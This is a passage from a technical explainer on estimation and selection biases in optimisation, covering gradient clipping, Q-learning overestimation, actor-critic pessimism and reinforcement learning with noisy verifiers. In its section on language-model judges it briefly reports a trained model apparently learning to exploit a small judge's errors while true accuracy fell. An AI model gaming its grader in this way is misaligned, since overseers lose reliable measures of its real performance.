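Gradient clipping limits the length of each gradient to a maximum c, usually to prevent a few extreme minibatches from destabilising training. Like taking the sign, it discards information about size. In the example with gradients of +11 and −1, the clipped gradient averages 0.1c − 0.9 for any c between 1 and 11, which is negative when c is below 9. With c = 5, the average is −0.4, compared with +0.2 without clipping, so clipped SGD moves in the wrong direction on average.

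With symmetric noise, clipping a single parameter's gradient can shorten the average step but cannot reverse it. Skewed noise is harmless if the optimiser averages enough examples before clipping. The average of 100 gradients from the example has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.36, so a clipping limit of 5 would almost never apply. Clipping each example's gradient before averaging would still cause the full bias.

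Clipping could not cause this bias in the full-batch experiments of Geiping and colleagues, because they clipped the gradient of the entire training set. This shortened the gradient without changing its direction, which had the same effect as lowering the learning rate whenever the gradient was large.

### Convergence to a maximum

Plain SGD can also end in the wrong place, even with an unbiased gradient and no signs or clipping. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li et al., 2022) studies the loss ½xw², where x is redrawn at random at each step. If x is 1 or −2 with equal probability, the average loss is −¼w², so w = 0 is a maximum and SGD should move away from it.

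One step multiplies w by 1 − ηx. At a learning rate of 1, this factor is 0 or 3 with equal probability. Once x = 1 occurs, w becomes zero and stays there, because every later gradient is also zero. The chance of avoiding x = 1 for ten steps is one in 1,024. The average of w over many runs still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, because the few remaining runs triple w at each step. Almost every run therefore ends at the maximum, w = 0, even though the average gradient is correct.

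In a typical run, w shrinks towards zero if the average of ln|1 − ηx| is negative. In this example, that happens for learning rates between 0.5 and about 1.28. At lower rates, the noise is too weak to overcome the average gradient, and SGD escapes. Ziyin and colleagues also construct problems where SGD tends to settle in sharper minima rather than flatter ones, and where AMSGrad converges to a maximum.

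These are worst cases that depend on a constant high learning rate and on noise that disappears at the bad point. But they show that an unbiased gradient doesn't guarantee a good result, and that the preference for flat minima depends on the kind of noise. At w = 0, every draw of x gives a loss of zero, so inflation is also zero. Lost performance is unlimited, because the true loss keeps falling as w moves away from 0.

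### Batch size and optimisers for language models

Language-model developers often train with large batches and Adam, partly because small batches have seemed unstable. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) tested batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences on a model with 30 million parameters, tuning four optimisers separately at each size. All four did best with a batch size of one. Their results were also closest together at that size, and SGD without momentum was competitive with Adam.

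Marek and colleagues suggest that large batches need more sophisticated optimisers because they allow fewer steps for the same amount of data. Each step must then be longer, and the gradient at the current parameters is a less accurate guide to the loss at the end of a long step. They also suggest that language-model training usually stops far from convergence, where the gradient is still large relative to the noise.

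The result held at a larger scale, with some qualifications. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, SGD with a batch of one matched AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with a batch of 512. But SGD was run with four learning rates, and AdamW only with its default settings. On a model with 124 million parameters, where the learning rate was tuned for both, SGD did slightly worse.

Marek and colleagues had to raise β₂ to make Adam work at small batch sizes. They kept the half-life of v constant in tokens rather than in steps by replacing β₂ with β₂^(B′/B) when the batch size changes from B to B′. A value of 0.95 at a batch size of 512 becomes 0.9999 at a batch size of one. With this change, small batches performed as well as large ones in a setting where an earlier study had found them worse. The rule fits the theory that smaller batches need a higher β₂, but Marek and colleagues have no theoretical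 explanation for why it works so well.

Adam's best learning rate rose only about threefold as the batch size went from 1 to 1,024. The η/B rule would have raised it by a factor of 1,024, and the square-root rule often recommended for Adam would have raised it by a factor of 32.

The choice of β₂ also affects which solutions Adam prefers. Cattaneo and Shigida extended the analysis of implicit penalties to Adam and found that, without minibatch noise, its memory adds a term proportional to

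β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)

that multiplies a measure of sharpness. At the default settings, this is 9 − 999 = −990. The negative sign means that Adam's memory favours sharper regions, unlike the penalty in SGD. Setting β₁ = β₂ removes the term. Minibatch noise adds terms that can counteract it, so in small batches a β₂ well above β₁ should favour flatter regions.

Cattaneo and Shigida predict that the preferred β₂ changes when the batch size is about twice tr(Σ)/‖∇L‖², the ratio of gradient noise to the squared length of the gradient. As predicted, when a small language model repeated its data until it overfitted, raising β₂ mostly lowered the best held-out loss with small batches and mostly raised it with large ones. The same reversal appeared in a 280-million-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens without repetition. They present the theory as a guide to the direction of the effect,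 because the derivation leaves out several terms and is less accurate for very small batches.

### A wrong direction and a lucky score

None of these biases is an optimizer's curse, because none of them favours parameters for having a lucky error. SignSGD shows the difference most clearly. In the example with gradients of +11 and −1, a step raises the true loss by 0.16γ on average. On the draw used for that step, the loss appears to fall by 2γ on average, so the inflation on that draw is 2.16γ.

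This inflation comes from reusing the draw, not from the biased direction. Ordinary SGD with learning rate γ moves in the right direction on average, but its score on the used draw is inflated by γ times the variance of the gradient, or about 13γ, which is more than the biased method's inflation.

When training repeats a fixed dataset, errors in the data can still cause the full curse under any of these optimisers. Minibatch noise, the learning rate and Adam's settings then influence which well-fitting solution training reaches, and so how much inflation results.

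## Q-learning and actor-critic methods

In supervised training, the curse appeared when an optimiser used the same errors repeatedly. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, can suffer from it even when every reward has fresh noise, because each training target contains a maximum over noisy estimates. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, equates the resulting "maximization bias" with the optimizer's curse.

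### A maximum in the training target

Q-learning is for tasks that need a series of decisions, such as video games. In each state s, the agent takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. The value of an action is the total reward that follows on average if the agent chooses the best actions from then on. Each further step multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, often 0.99. The algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of every value, and after each move it shifts this estimate a small fraction of the way towards the target

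r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. If a neural network stores the estimates, SGD makes the shift by reducing the squared difference between the estimate and the target.

The true value of the best next action is unknown, so Q-learning's target uses the highest estimate, which is too high on average. SGD then fits the inflated target as if it were a correct label. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reports that Q-learning settled on values above the optimal ones when random noise with mean zero was added to the estimates in the target. A target that averages over the policy's actions instead of taking the maximum does not have this bias, because the added noise averages out.

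### A worse action that looks better

The standard example has two states, A and B. From A, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also gives a reward of 0 but leads to B, where every action ends the episode with a random reward that has mean −0.1 and variance 1. The expected total reward for going left is therefore −0.1, so the agent should always go right.

Suppose B has ten actions and the agent has tried each of them n times, so each estimate is an average of n rewards, with a standard error of 1/√n. The highest of ten standard normal errors averages 1.54, so the highest estimate averages −0.1 + 1.54/√n.

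| Tries per action | Average of the highest estimate | Chance that it is above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 99.6% |
| 25 | 0.21 | 97.5% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 82% |
| 400 | −0.02 | 21% |

After four tries of each action, the target for going left is almost certainly above zero, so the learner will come to prefer B. The target's average falls below zero only after about 237 tries per action, or 2,370 visits to B.

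B's actions are all equally good, so choosing among them does no harm. But the agent also uses their inflated maximum when it chooses at A, an earlier state, and this makes it choose wrongly there. The loss here is only 0.1 per episode, much less than the inflation of 0.77 after four tries.

An agent that keeps acting will correct the error faster than the table suggests, because it tends to retry the action with the highest estimate and then receives −0.1 on average. The correction is still slow. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) ran the example with an agent that acts at random 10% of the time, so even the best policy goes left in 5% of episodes. After 500 episodes, Q-learning still went left nearly twice that often.

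### How inflation spreads to earlier states

Each state's estimates feed into the targets of the states before it, so inflation can accumulate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) restates a 1993 result by Thrun and Schwartz. If errors are spread evenly between −ε and +ε and m actions are equally good, a single target is too high by γε(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. For ten actions and γ = 0.99, this is 0.81ε. If every state in a long task has such errors, each one inherits 99% of the next state's inflation and adds its own 0.81ε, so the total approaches 81ε.

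Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that raising all values by the same amount leaves the order of the actions intact, so inflation alone need not change what the agent does. It does harm when some values are inflated more than others, as in the two-state example, where going left leads to ten noisy estimates and going right leads to none.

They also prove that the bias does not require random or independent errors. Suppose all m actions in a state are equally good, and the errors in their estimates add up to zero but have a mean square of C. The highest estimate is then too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With ten actions and C = 1, it is too high by at least one third.

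### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

The bias arises because the same errors determine both which action looks best and how good it looks. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), Hado van Hasselt proposed keeping two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and using each experience to update only one. When the algorithm updates Q₁, it finds the action that Q₁ rates highest in the next state but takes that action's value from Q₂. It reverses the roles when it updates Q₂.

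If the two sets have independent errors, the value is an unbiased estimate for the chosen action, like a test on examples held back from training. In the two-state example with four tries per action in each set, this value averages −0.1. It is above zero 42% of the time, compared with more than 99% for the highest of ten estimates.

However, Q-learning needs the value of the best action, not of the chosen one. In the first section's example, where the true values were −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picked a wrong option 27% of the time. An independent estimate of the chosen option's value therefore averages at most 0.73, while the best option is worth 1. Double Q-learning relies on such an estimate, so it can underestimate the value of the best action.

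### Overestimation in Atari games

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the bias in DQN, a version of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the values of actions from the pixels of Atari games. They compared the network's average estimate with the discounted reward its policy earned. The estimates were too high in all 49 games, by varying amounts. These games are deterministic, so the errors came from the network's imperfect estimates rather than from random rewards.

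Double DQN reduces the bias by using a component that DQN already had, the *target network*, which is an older copy of the network that DQN uses to compute stable targets. The current network picks the action, and the older copy supplies its value. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN, and the mean rose from 241% to 330%.

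In the games Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores dropped when its value estimates began to rise sharply during training, while Double DQN was much more stable. But less overestimation did not always come with better play. DQN already played Pong optimally despite slight overestimation, and in Centipede, switching to Double DQN lowered the score from 63% to 21%.

### When gradient steps replace the maximum

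A robot arm can apply any force within a range, so an algorithm cannot list its actions and take the one with the highest estimate. *Actor-critic* methods use two networks instead. The critic estimates the value of an action, and the actor outputs an action for each state. In the version considered here, training repeatedly adjusts the actor's parameters to raise the critic's estimate. No step compares a set of candidates, so this version is a direct test of whether gradient ascent on a noisy score produces the optimizer's curse.

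*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proves that gradient updates to an actor suffer from the optimizer's curse under some conditions. The proof compares two small updates of equal length to the same actor. Following the gradient of the critic's estimate produces the *approximate* policy, while following the gradient of the true value, which is unknown in practice, produces the *ideal* policy.

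1. The critic rates the approximate policy at least as highly as the ideal one, because a small step along the gradient of the critic's estimate raises that estimate as much as any step of the same length can.
2. By assumption, the critic does not underestimate the ideal policy on average over states.
3. The ideal policy's true value is at least as high as the approximate policy's, because its step followed the gradient of the true value.

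Together, these statements imply that the critic's estimate for the approximate policy is at least as high as that policy's true value. This argument resembles the proof for lists in the first section, with a neighbouring policy in place of the best option. If the steps differ in length, the proof needs the stronger assumption that the critic is right on average for every policy on a stretch between the current one and the ideal one.

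The argument needs the assumption in step 2, because a critic whose estimates are too low everywhere could still underestimate after the update. It also doesn't give the size of the bias, but we can calculate that in the one-parameter problem. Suppose the critic is right about the current action's value, but its slope has an error with mean zero and variance s². After a step with learning rate η, the critic overestimates the new action's value by ηs² on average, which is the same inflation SGD produced on a draw it had just used.

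The bias may be small after one step, but the critic's error persists into the next. If the critic stays fixed and has a single peak, the actor climbs towards that peak and the bias approaches that of an argmax. If the critic also trains, its targets include its own estimates for the actor's new actions, so the overestimation spreads to earlier states, as in Q-learning. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a poor critic rates poor actions highly and the next policy update reinforces them.

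"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" measured the bias in the critic's value estimates in DDPG, an actor-critic method, on simulated one-legged and two-legged walking robots. At intervals over a million training steps, it compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the rewards from 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The critic clearly overestimated the rewards on both robots.

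Another experiment in the paper separates the actor's influence from ordinary errors in the critic. With a fixed policy, the value estimates converged to similar levels with or without a slow-moving target network for the critic. When the policy was also learning from the critic, the estimates diverged without a target network. Noise in the critic was therefore much more damaging when an actor was optimising against it.

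### Taking the lower of two estimates

Double DQN's remedy worked poorly in actor-critic methods because the actor changes slowly, which leaves the current critic and its older copy too similar to provide independent estimates. Training two actors and two critics, as in the original double Q-learning, reduced the bias but did not remove it, because the critics learned from the same stored experience and used each other's estimates as targets.

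Fujimoto and colleagues instead train two critics and use the lower of their estimates in the target, a rule called *clipped double Q-learning*. They combine it with less frequent updates of the actor and small random changes to the actions in the target, and call the full method TD3. The table gives average rewards on four simulated robots when only the rule for computing the target changes.

| Value used in the target | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
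|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Older copy, as in Double DQN | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| Other critic, as in double Q-learning | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Lower of two critics | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |

Using the lower estimate worked much better than using a single critic on three robots, and on Ant it raised the reward almost fivefold. On HalfCheetah, it did slightly worse.

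Taking the minimum of two critics' estimates introduces its own bias. If the critics have independent errors with standard deviation 1, the lower estimate for a fixed action is on average 0.56 too low, and the higher is too high by the same amount. If their errors are always identical, taking the minimum does not correct any overestimation. The net bias depends on how similar the critics are and how strongly the actor has exploited their errors.

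Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation far preferable to overestimation, because the policy avoids actions with low estimates and so does not spread their errors. This is true of the actor's choices, but *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) notes that the targets pass both kinds of bias back to earlier states. If the policy avoids an undervalued action, it also collects no data that could correct the estimate. Tasdighi, Werge and colleagues warn in *Exploring Pessimism and Optimism Dynamics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that such pessimism can limit exploration, and they found that the best degree of pessimism depends on the task.

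Setting the target to the critics' mean estimate minus β times their standard deviation makes the degree of pessimism adjustable. With two critics and β = 1, the target equals the lower estimate, and a smaller β makes it less pessimistic. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) derives an upper limit on overestimation from the critic's uncertainty and subtracts a correction based on it.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

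In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded experience. This suits tasks where experiments are expensive or dangerous, but the agent can't correct an inflated estimate by acting on it and observing the result, as an online agent can. Even if the noise in the recorded rewards was independent, the errors persist because the data is fixed.

This gets worse when some actions have far fewer recorded rewards than others. Suppose the dataset for state B has 100 rewards for one action and a single reward for each of the other nine. The highest of the nine single rewards averages 1.39, so the learner will usually choose one of those nine actions. In more than 99% of such datasets, at least one of the ten estimates is above zero, and the learner then wrongly goes left from A.

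The usual remedy is to lower each estimate by an amount that grows with its uncertainty. If the learner subtracts two standard errors, an estimate based on 100 rewards falls by 0.2 and an estimate based on one reward falls by 2. The learner now wrongly goes left in only about 15% of datasets. Like Bayesian shrinkage, this method penalises uncertain options and can change which action the learner chooses. Unlike shrinkage, which is meant to give estimates that are right on average, it deliberately makes them too low.

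Simple standard errors are not available for neural networks. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes two substitutes: subtracting a term for uncertainty from the value estimate, and learning a lower bound on the value. Conservative Q-learning, one of the best-performing offline methods, does the second by adding a penalty to the training loss that keeps value estimates low. The *Tutorial* explains that such pessimism is often necessary when the data cover only some of the possible states and actions, because it keeps the policy close to what the data cover. However, the policy may then ignore a better action that the dataset rarely or never contains.

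### Whether overestimation still limits current methods

Double DQN reduced overestimation in Atari games, but Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that it still overestimated in 56 of 57 games. They trained two sets of value estimates, which shared most of one network, on different batches of experience and used values from each set in the other's targets. This lowered overestimation in 42 games and improved play in 47. A summary score that leaves out the most extreme results rose by 31%.

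Making the estimates more independent reduced overestimation further but did not improve play. With two fully separate networks, the method often underestimated values, and the gain over Double DQN shrank to 23%. When each separate network also had its own store of experience, overestimation fell again but performance dropped substantially. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that networks trained on different data need to generalise better, and that sharing layers makes this easier.

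For actor-critic methods, general techniques for stabilising networks may now matter more than methods designed to correct overestimation. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 60 combinations of techniques on 14 simulated robot tasks. Overestimation was still associated with poor performance, but *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside a network, reduced it more than methods meant to do so. In networks that already had such stabilisers, adding clipped double Q-learning or a similar correction often made performance worse.

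Murphy gives one reason why layer normalisation helps. If the signals entering the critic's last layer have bounded length, that layer's weights limit how large the value estimate can be. The critic therefore cannot assign enormous values to actions unlike any in its data, where an actor would otherwise find the largest errors. Layer normalisation does not remove smaller errors, however. Nauman and colleagues tested it on two groups of tasks, and on one of them it did poorly and another form of normalisation did better.

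*Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews several recent methods that made large critics work well in simulated robot control, but concludes that overfitting and instability remain when critics train repeatedly on stored experience. Its method restricts how the critic's weights can change during training, which improved performance without using a more pessimistic estimate.

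## Reinforcement learning with random grading errors

Unlike Q-learning, the policy-gradient methods used to train language models to reason do not take a maximum over noisy estimates. In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model samples answers to a problem, a verifier grades them, and a gradient step makes the answers with high grades more likely. The verifier may compare the final answer with an answer key, run a program against unit tests, or use another language model to judge the answer.

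All of these verifiers make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives (correct answers marked wrong) and no false positives (wrong answers marked correct). A language model produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors, which depend on other features of the problem or answer, but not random ones.

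### An unbiased gradient with more variance

As before, fresh noise with mean zero leaves the policy gradient unbiased and raises only its variance, so training needs more samples. Suppose a model answers correctly half the time, and one parameter sets the log-odds of a correct answer. Correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and the baseline is 0.5. Without noise, every sampled answer gives a gradient of exactly 0.25. Adding noise with standard deviation 1 to the reward keeps the average gradient at 0.25 but gives single gradients a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over 100 answers reduces this to 0.05.

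A small optimizer's curse remains on the answers just used for training. A step with learning rate η raises the probability of answers that were graded too high by chance. If we estimate the new model's reward by reweighting the same graded answers, the estimate is too high by ηs²‖∇log p(y)‖² on average for a single answer, where s² is the variance of the noise. With η = 0.1, this is 0.025 in the example. SGD produced the same bias on a used draw in the one-parameter problem, but estimates from newly graded answers don't have it.

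### How GRPO compares answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard RLVR method, takes its baseline from other answers to the same problem:

1. The model samples a group of answers to one problem, often 8 or 16.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
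4. A gradient step raises or lowers the probability of each answer in proportion to its advantage.

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. When GRPO reuses a group for several updates, it *clips* the updates, which removes the incentive to move an answer's probability far from what it was when the answer was sampled. Many versions also penalize KL divergence from the starting model.

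Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes noise shrink the average update, which it would otherwise leave unchanged. The update's average direction stays the same. For example, in a large group where half the answers are correct, with rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the advantages of correct and wrong answers differ by 1/0.5 = 2. Adding noise with standard deviation 1 raises the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.5 to 1.12, which reduces the average difference to 0.89.

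Normalisation can also create a gradient where there should be none. If all eight answers are wrong, a perfect verifier causes no update. A single false positive gives one of them an advantage of +2.65, more than the correct answers received in the group above. Random errors reinforce a different wrong answer each time, so these updates largely cancel.

### When learning succeeds, stalls or reverses

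Most verifiers give only 0 or 1, so their errors cannot average zero for every answer. A correct answer can only lose reward through an error, and a wrong one can only gain it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the outcome depends mainly on

J = TPR − FPR.

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate.

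Let p be the probability of a wrong answer. The verifier accepts a share m = TPR − Jp of all answers, so rewards have standard deviation σ(p) = √(m(1 − m)). Correct answers earn J more than wrong ones on average, which makes the advantage gap J/σ(p). The gradient step changes the log-odds of a wrong answer by −p(1 − p) times this gap. Converting log-odds into a probability brings in a second factor of p(1 − p):

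dp/dt = −η (J/σ(p)) p²(1 − p)².

If J is above 0, p falls towards 0 and the model learns. If J is 0, p does not change on average. If J is below 0, p rises towards 1.

Suppose TPR is 0.8, FPR is 0.3 and half the answers are wrong. Then J is 0.5, the verifier accepts 55% of answers, and σ(p) is about 0.50. The advantage gap is about 1.0, compared with 2.0 for a perfect verifier, so learning is half as fast.

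Rad and colleagues summarise the result as "rate, not fate", because any verifier with J above 0 leads to the same endpoint. However, the delay grows as the model improves. Solving the equation from p = 0.5 shows that training takes 2.3 times as long with this verifier as with a perfect one to get wrong answers down to 10%, and 4.6 times as long to reach 1%. With a perfect verifier, the spread of rewards shrinks as wrong answers become rare, which enlarges the advantages. False negatives keep the spread from shrinking, so p eventually falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t².

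The reported score is wrong here too, but because of the grading errors themselves rather than selection. Average reward is FPR plus J times true accuracy. With the verifier above, a model that is right half the time scores 0.55, and a perfect one scores 0.8. Anyone who knows the two error rates can convert the reported score into true accuracy.

### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems using GRPO with no KL penalty. They flipped the unit-test verdicts at random during training, then measured accuracy on 594 other problems without added errors. The model solved 12.8% of these 594 problems before training. The table shows averages over five runs after two passes through the training problems.

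| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction changed at J = 0, as the theory predicts. The two rows with J = 0.3 also fit the formula. If every problem had the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the advantage gap would be 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives, because false positives add far more variation to the rewards when most answers are wrong. Near perfect accuracy, false negatives slow learning more.

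The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than one would expect from the formula. At the starting accuracy, the advantage gap is about a fifteenth of its noise-free size, yet the model lost 12.6 points while the noise-free runs gained 8. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing models wrote longer answers, which the training software cut off and graded as wrong, and that these extra false negatives lowered J further.

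The experiment cannot show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up. After a fixed amount of training, a delay is lost performance.

With a KL penalty, some of the loss is permanent. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that random errors then lower the accuracy at which training settles. If a₀ is the starting accuracy and β the weight of the penalty, the final accuracy a satisfies

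ln(a/(1 − a)) = ln(a₀/(1 − a₀)) + J/(βσ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards at accuracy a. For a₀ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, a perfect verifier leads to nearly 100%. The verifier with TPR 0.8 and FPR 0.3 leads to 91%, however long training lasts.

### How much noise a model tolerates

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed. Each time a problem came up, they chose at random, with a set probability, whether to invert every test result for the whole group of 16 answers. The table gives the average reward on 90 other problems, graded correctly, at two fixed points late in training.

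| Groups inverted | Reward | Change in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 15% | 0.885 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | 0.876 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

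The model started at 0.487, so it kept nearly all of its improvement with up to 30% of groups inverted. The intervals come from three to six runs per setting and include losses of about 3 to 4 points even at low noise rates. They don't account for the uncertainty from testing on only 90 problems.

Some models tolerate grading errors less well than others. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that inverted the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% when trained without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were inverted, even though J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

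### Whole groups and single answers

Grading errors that affect a whole group do less harm than the same number of errors spread across individual answers. At a 10% error rate, Qwen3 8B ended at 0.883 when Plesner and colleagues inverted the grades of whole groups and at 0.863 when they inverted those of individual answers. GLM4 9B ended at 0.895 and 0.835, respectively. The comparison is tentative because the individual-answer settings had only one or two runs.

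Normalisation explains much of the difference between whole-group and single-answer errors. Inverting a whole group turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − 2f)A, which has the same sign as A as long as f is below one half. Inverting single answers with the same probability gives each answer the same average reward, but it also widens the spread of rewards within the group, so normalisation shrinks the advantages further. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and f is 10%. In a large group, the gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is 3.33 without errors, 2.67 with whole-group errors and 2.08 with single-answer errors.

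Scattered errors also create updates from groups that should produce none. If all 16 answers are correct, inverting the whole group's grades leaves the rewards equal, so there is no update. With scattered errors at a rate of 10%, the verifier rejects at least one of the 16 correct answers 81% of the time. If it rejects only one, that answer gets an advantage of −3.87. All-correct groups become more common as the model improves.

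Real errors probably lie between these extremes. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to the same problem, although the problem's difficulty may explain part of this correlation.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B ended at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one's approvals were more often wrong. Each judge had only one run, so the cause is uncertain. But the growing gap between the smaller judge's scores and true performance suggests that Qwen3 8B had learned to exploit the judge's errors.

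### When early luck decides the outcome

Even with unbiased gradients, learning can still fail in another way because the policy chooses its own data. If a good action happens to get low rewards early on, the policy takes it less often and collects fewer rewards that could correct the mistake. Theorists study this in the *bandit* problem, where the learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions with random rewards. The policy-gradient method for this problem keeps one parameter per action and converts the parameters into the probabilities of choosing each action.

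Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives +1 with probability 0.55 and −1 with probability 0.45, so the second is better by 0.1 on average. With a learning rate of 1 and no baseline, the better action gets −1 on each of its first four tries in 4% of runs. The probability of choosing it then falls from 50% to 0.2%, or about once in 500 steps. With a learning rate of 0.05, the same four rewards lower the probability only to 45%.

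This failure lowers performance without inflating the reported score. The policy keeps choosing the action with a reward of 0, so its reported score of 0 is accurate.

The policy does recover eventually. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that this algorithm converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, if no two actions have the same average reward. The main step shows that the policy cannot choose a single action forever:

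1. Suppose that from some point on it chose only one action. The probabilities of all the other actions, added up over time, would then have to be finite.
2. Each update to a parameter is limited by one of these small probabilities, so every parameter would stay within bounds.
3. Every action would then keep a probability above some fixed minimum, and the policy would choose each of them infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

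With two actions, the policy therefore keeps trying both, and the average update always favours the better one. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves that with a small enough constant learning rate, the shortfall in average reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The gradient noise vanishes as the probability of choosing one action approaches 1, whereas in the one-parameter problem a constant learning rate left the parameter fluctuating indefinitely.

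Eventual recovery can still take too long to be useful. In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) measure *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. For two actions whose average rewards differ by Δ, regret grows only logarithmically if the learning rate is somewhat below Δ. With Δ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.05, their bound on regret is about 120 over a million steps, while always taking the worse action would lose 100,000.

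When the learning rate is above Δ, regret on some problems grows as a power of the number of steps T. With Δ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1, it grows at least roughly as T^0.9, so halving the average loss per step takes about a thousand times as many steps. In the proof, a run of bad luck like the one above pushes the better action's probability below 1/(2T), after which the policy will probably not try that action again in the remaining steps. The safe learning rate depends on Δ, which the learner usually does not know.

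### Why the baseline matters

Early luck can trap a policy even when the rewards contain no errors. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tested a choice between two actions, one with a constant reward of 1 and the other with a constant reward of 0. The policy was trained with the *natural* policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the chosen action, so its steps do not shrink as the policy becomes certain. With a baseline of −1, both rewards are above the baseline, so choosing either action makes it more probable. At three increasing learning rates, with 100 runs each, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the worse action.

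The baseline does not affect the average gradient, so it is usually chosen to reduce variance. Chung and colleagues show that lower variance is not always safer. In a problem with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the baseline with the least variance can fall below 0.7. Each try of the second-best action then reinforces it, and the policy may settle on it permanently. With a higher baseline that has more variance, the policy converges to the best action with probability 1.

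*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) similarly finds that using the policy's average reward as the baseline makes the natural policy gradient converge to the best action, even though the variance of its updates stays unbounded. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive. GRPO's baseline, the group's mean reward, estimates the same average, so GRPO never reinforces every answer in a group.

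The problem is more severe for language models when correct answers are rare. In the equation of Rad and colleagues, a model with p = 1 never improves, because it produces no correct answer to reinforce. The equation describes averages over very large groups. With finite groups, p also drifts randomly around its predicted path, and when J is 0, p changes only through this drift. The drift may be one reason the runs with half the groups inverted varied so widely and on average ended below their starting point.

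### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, one can adjust the rewards so that they are right on average. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each reward r with

(r − FPR)/J.

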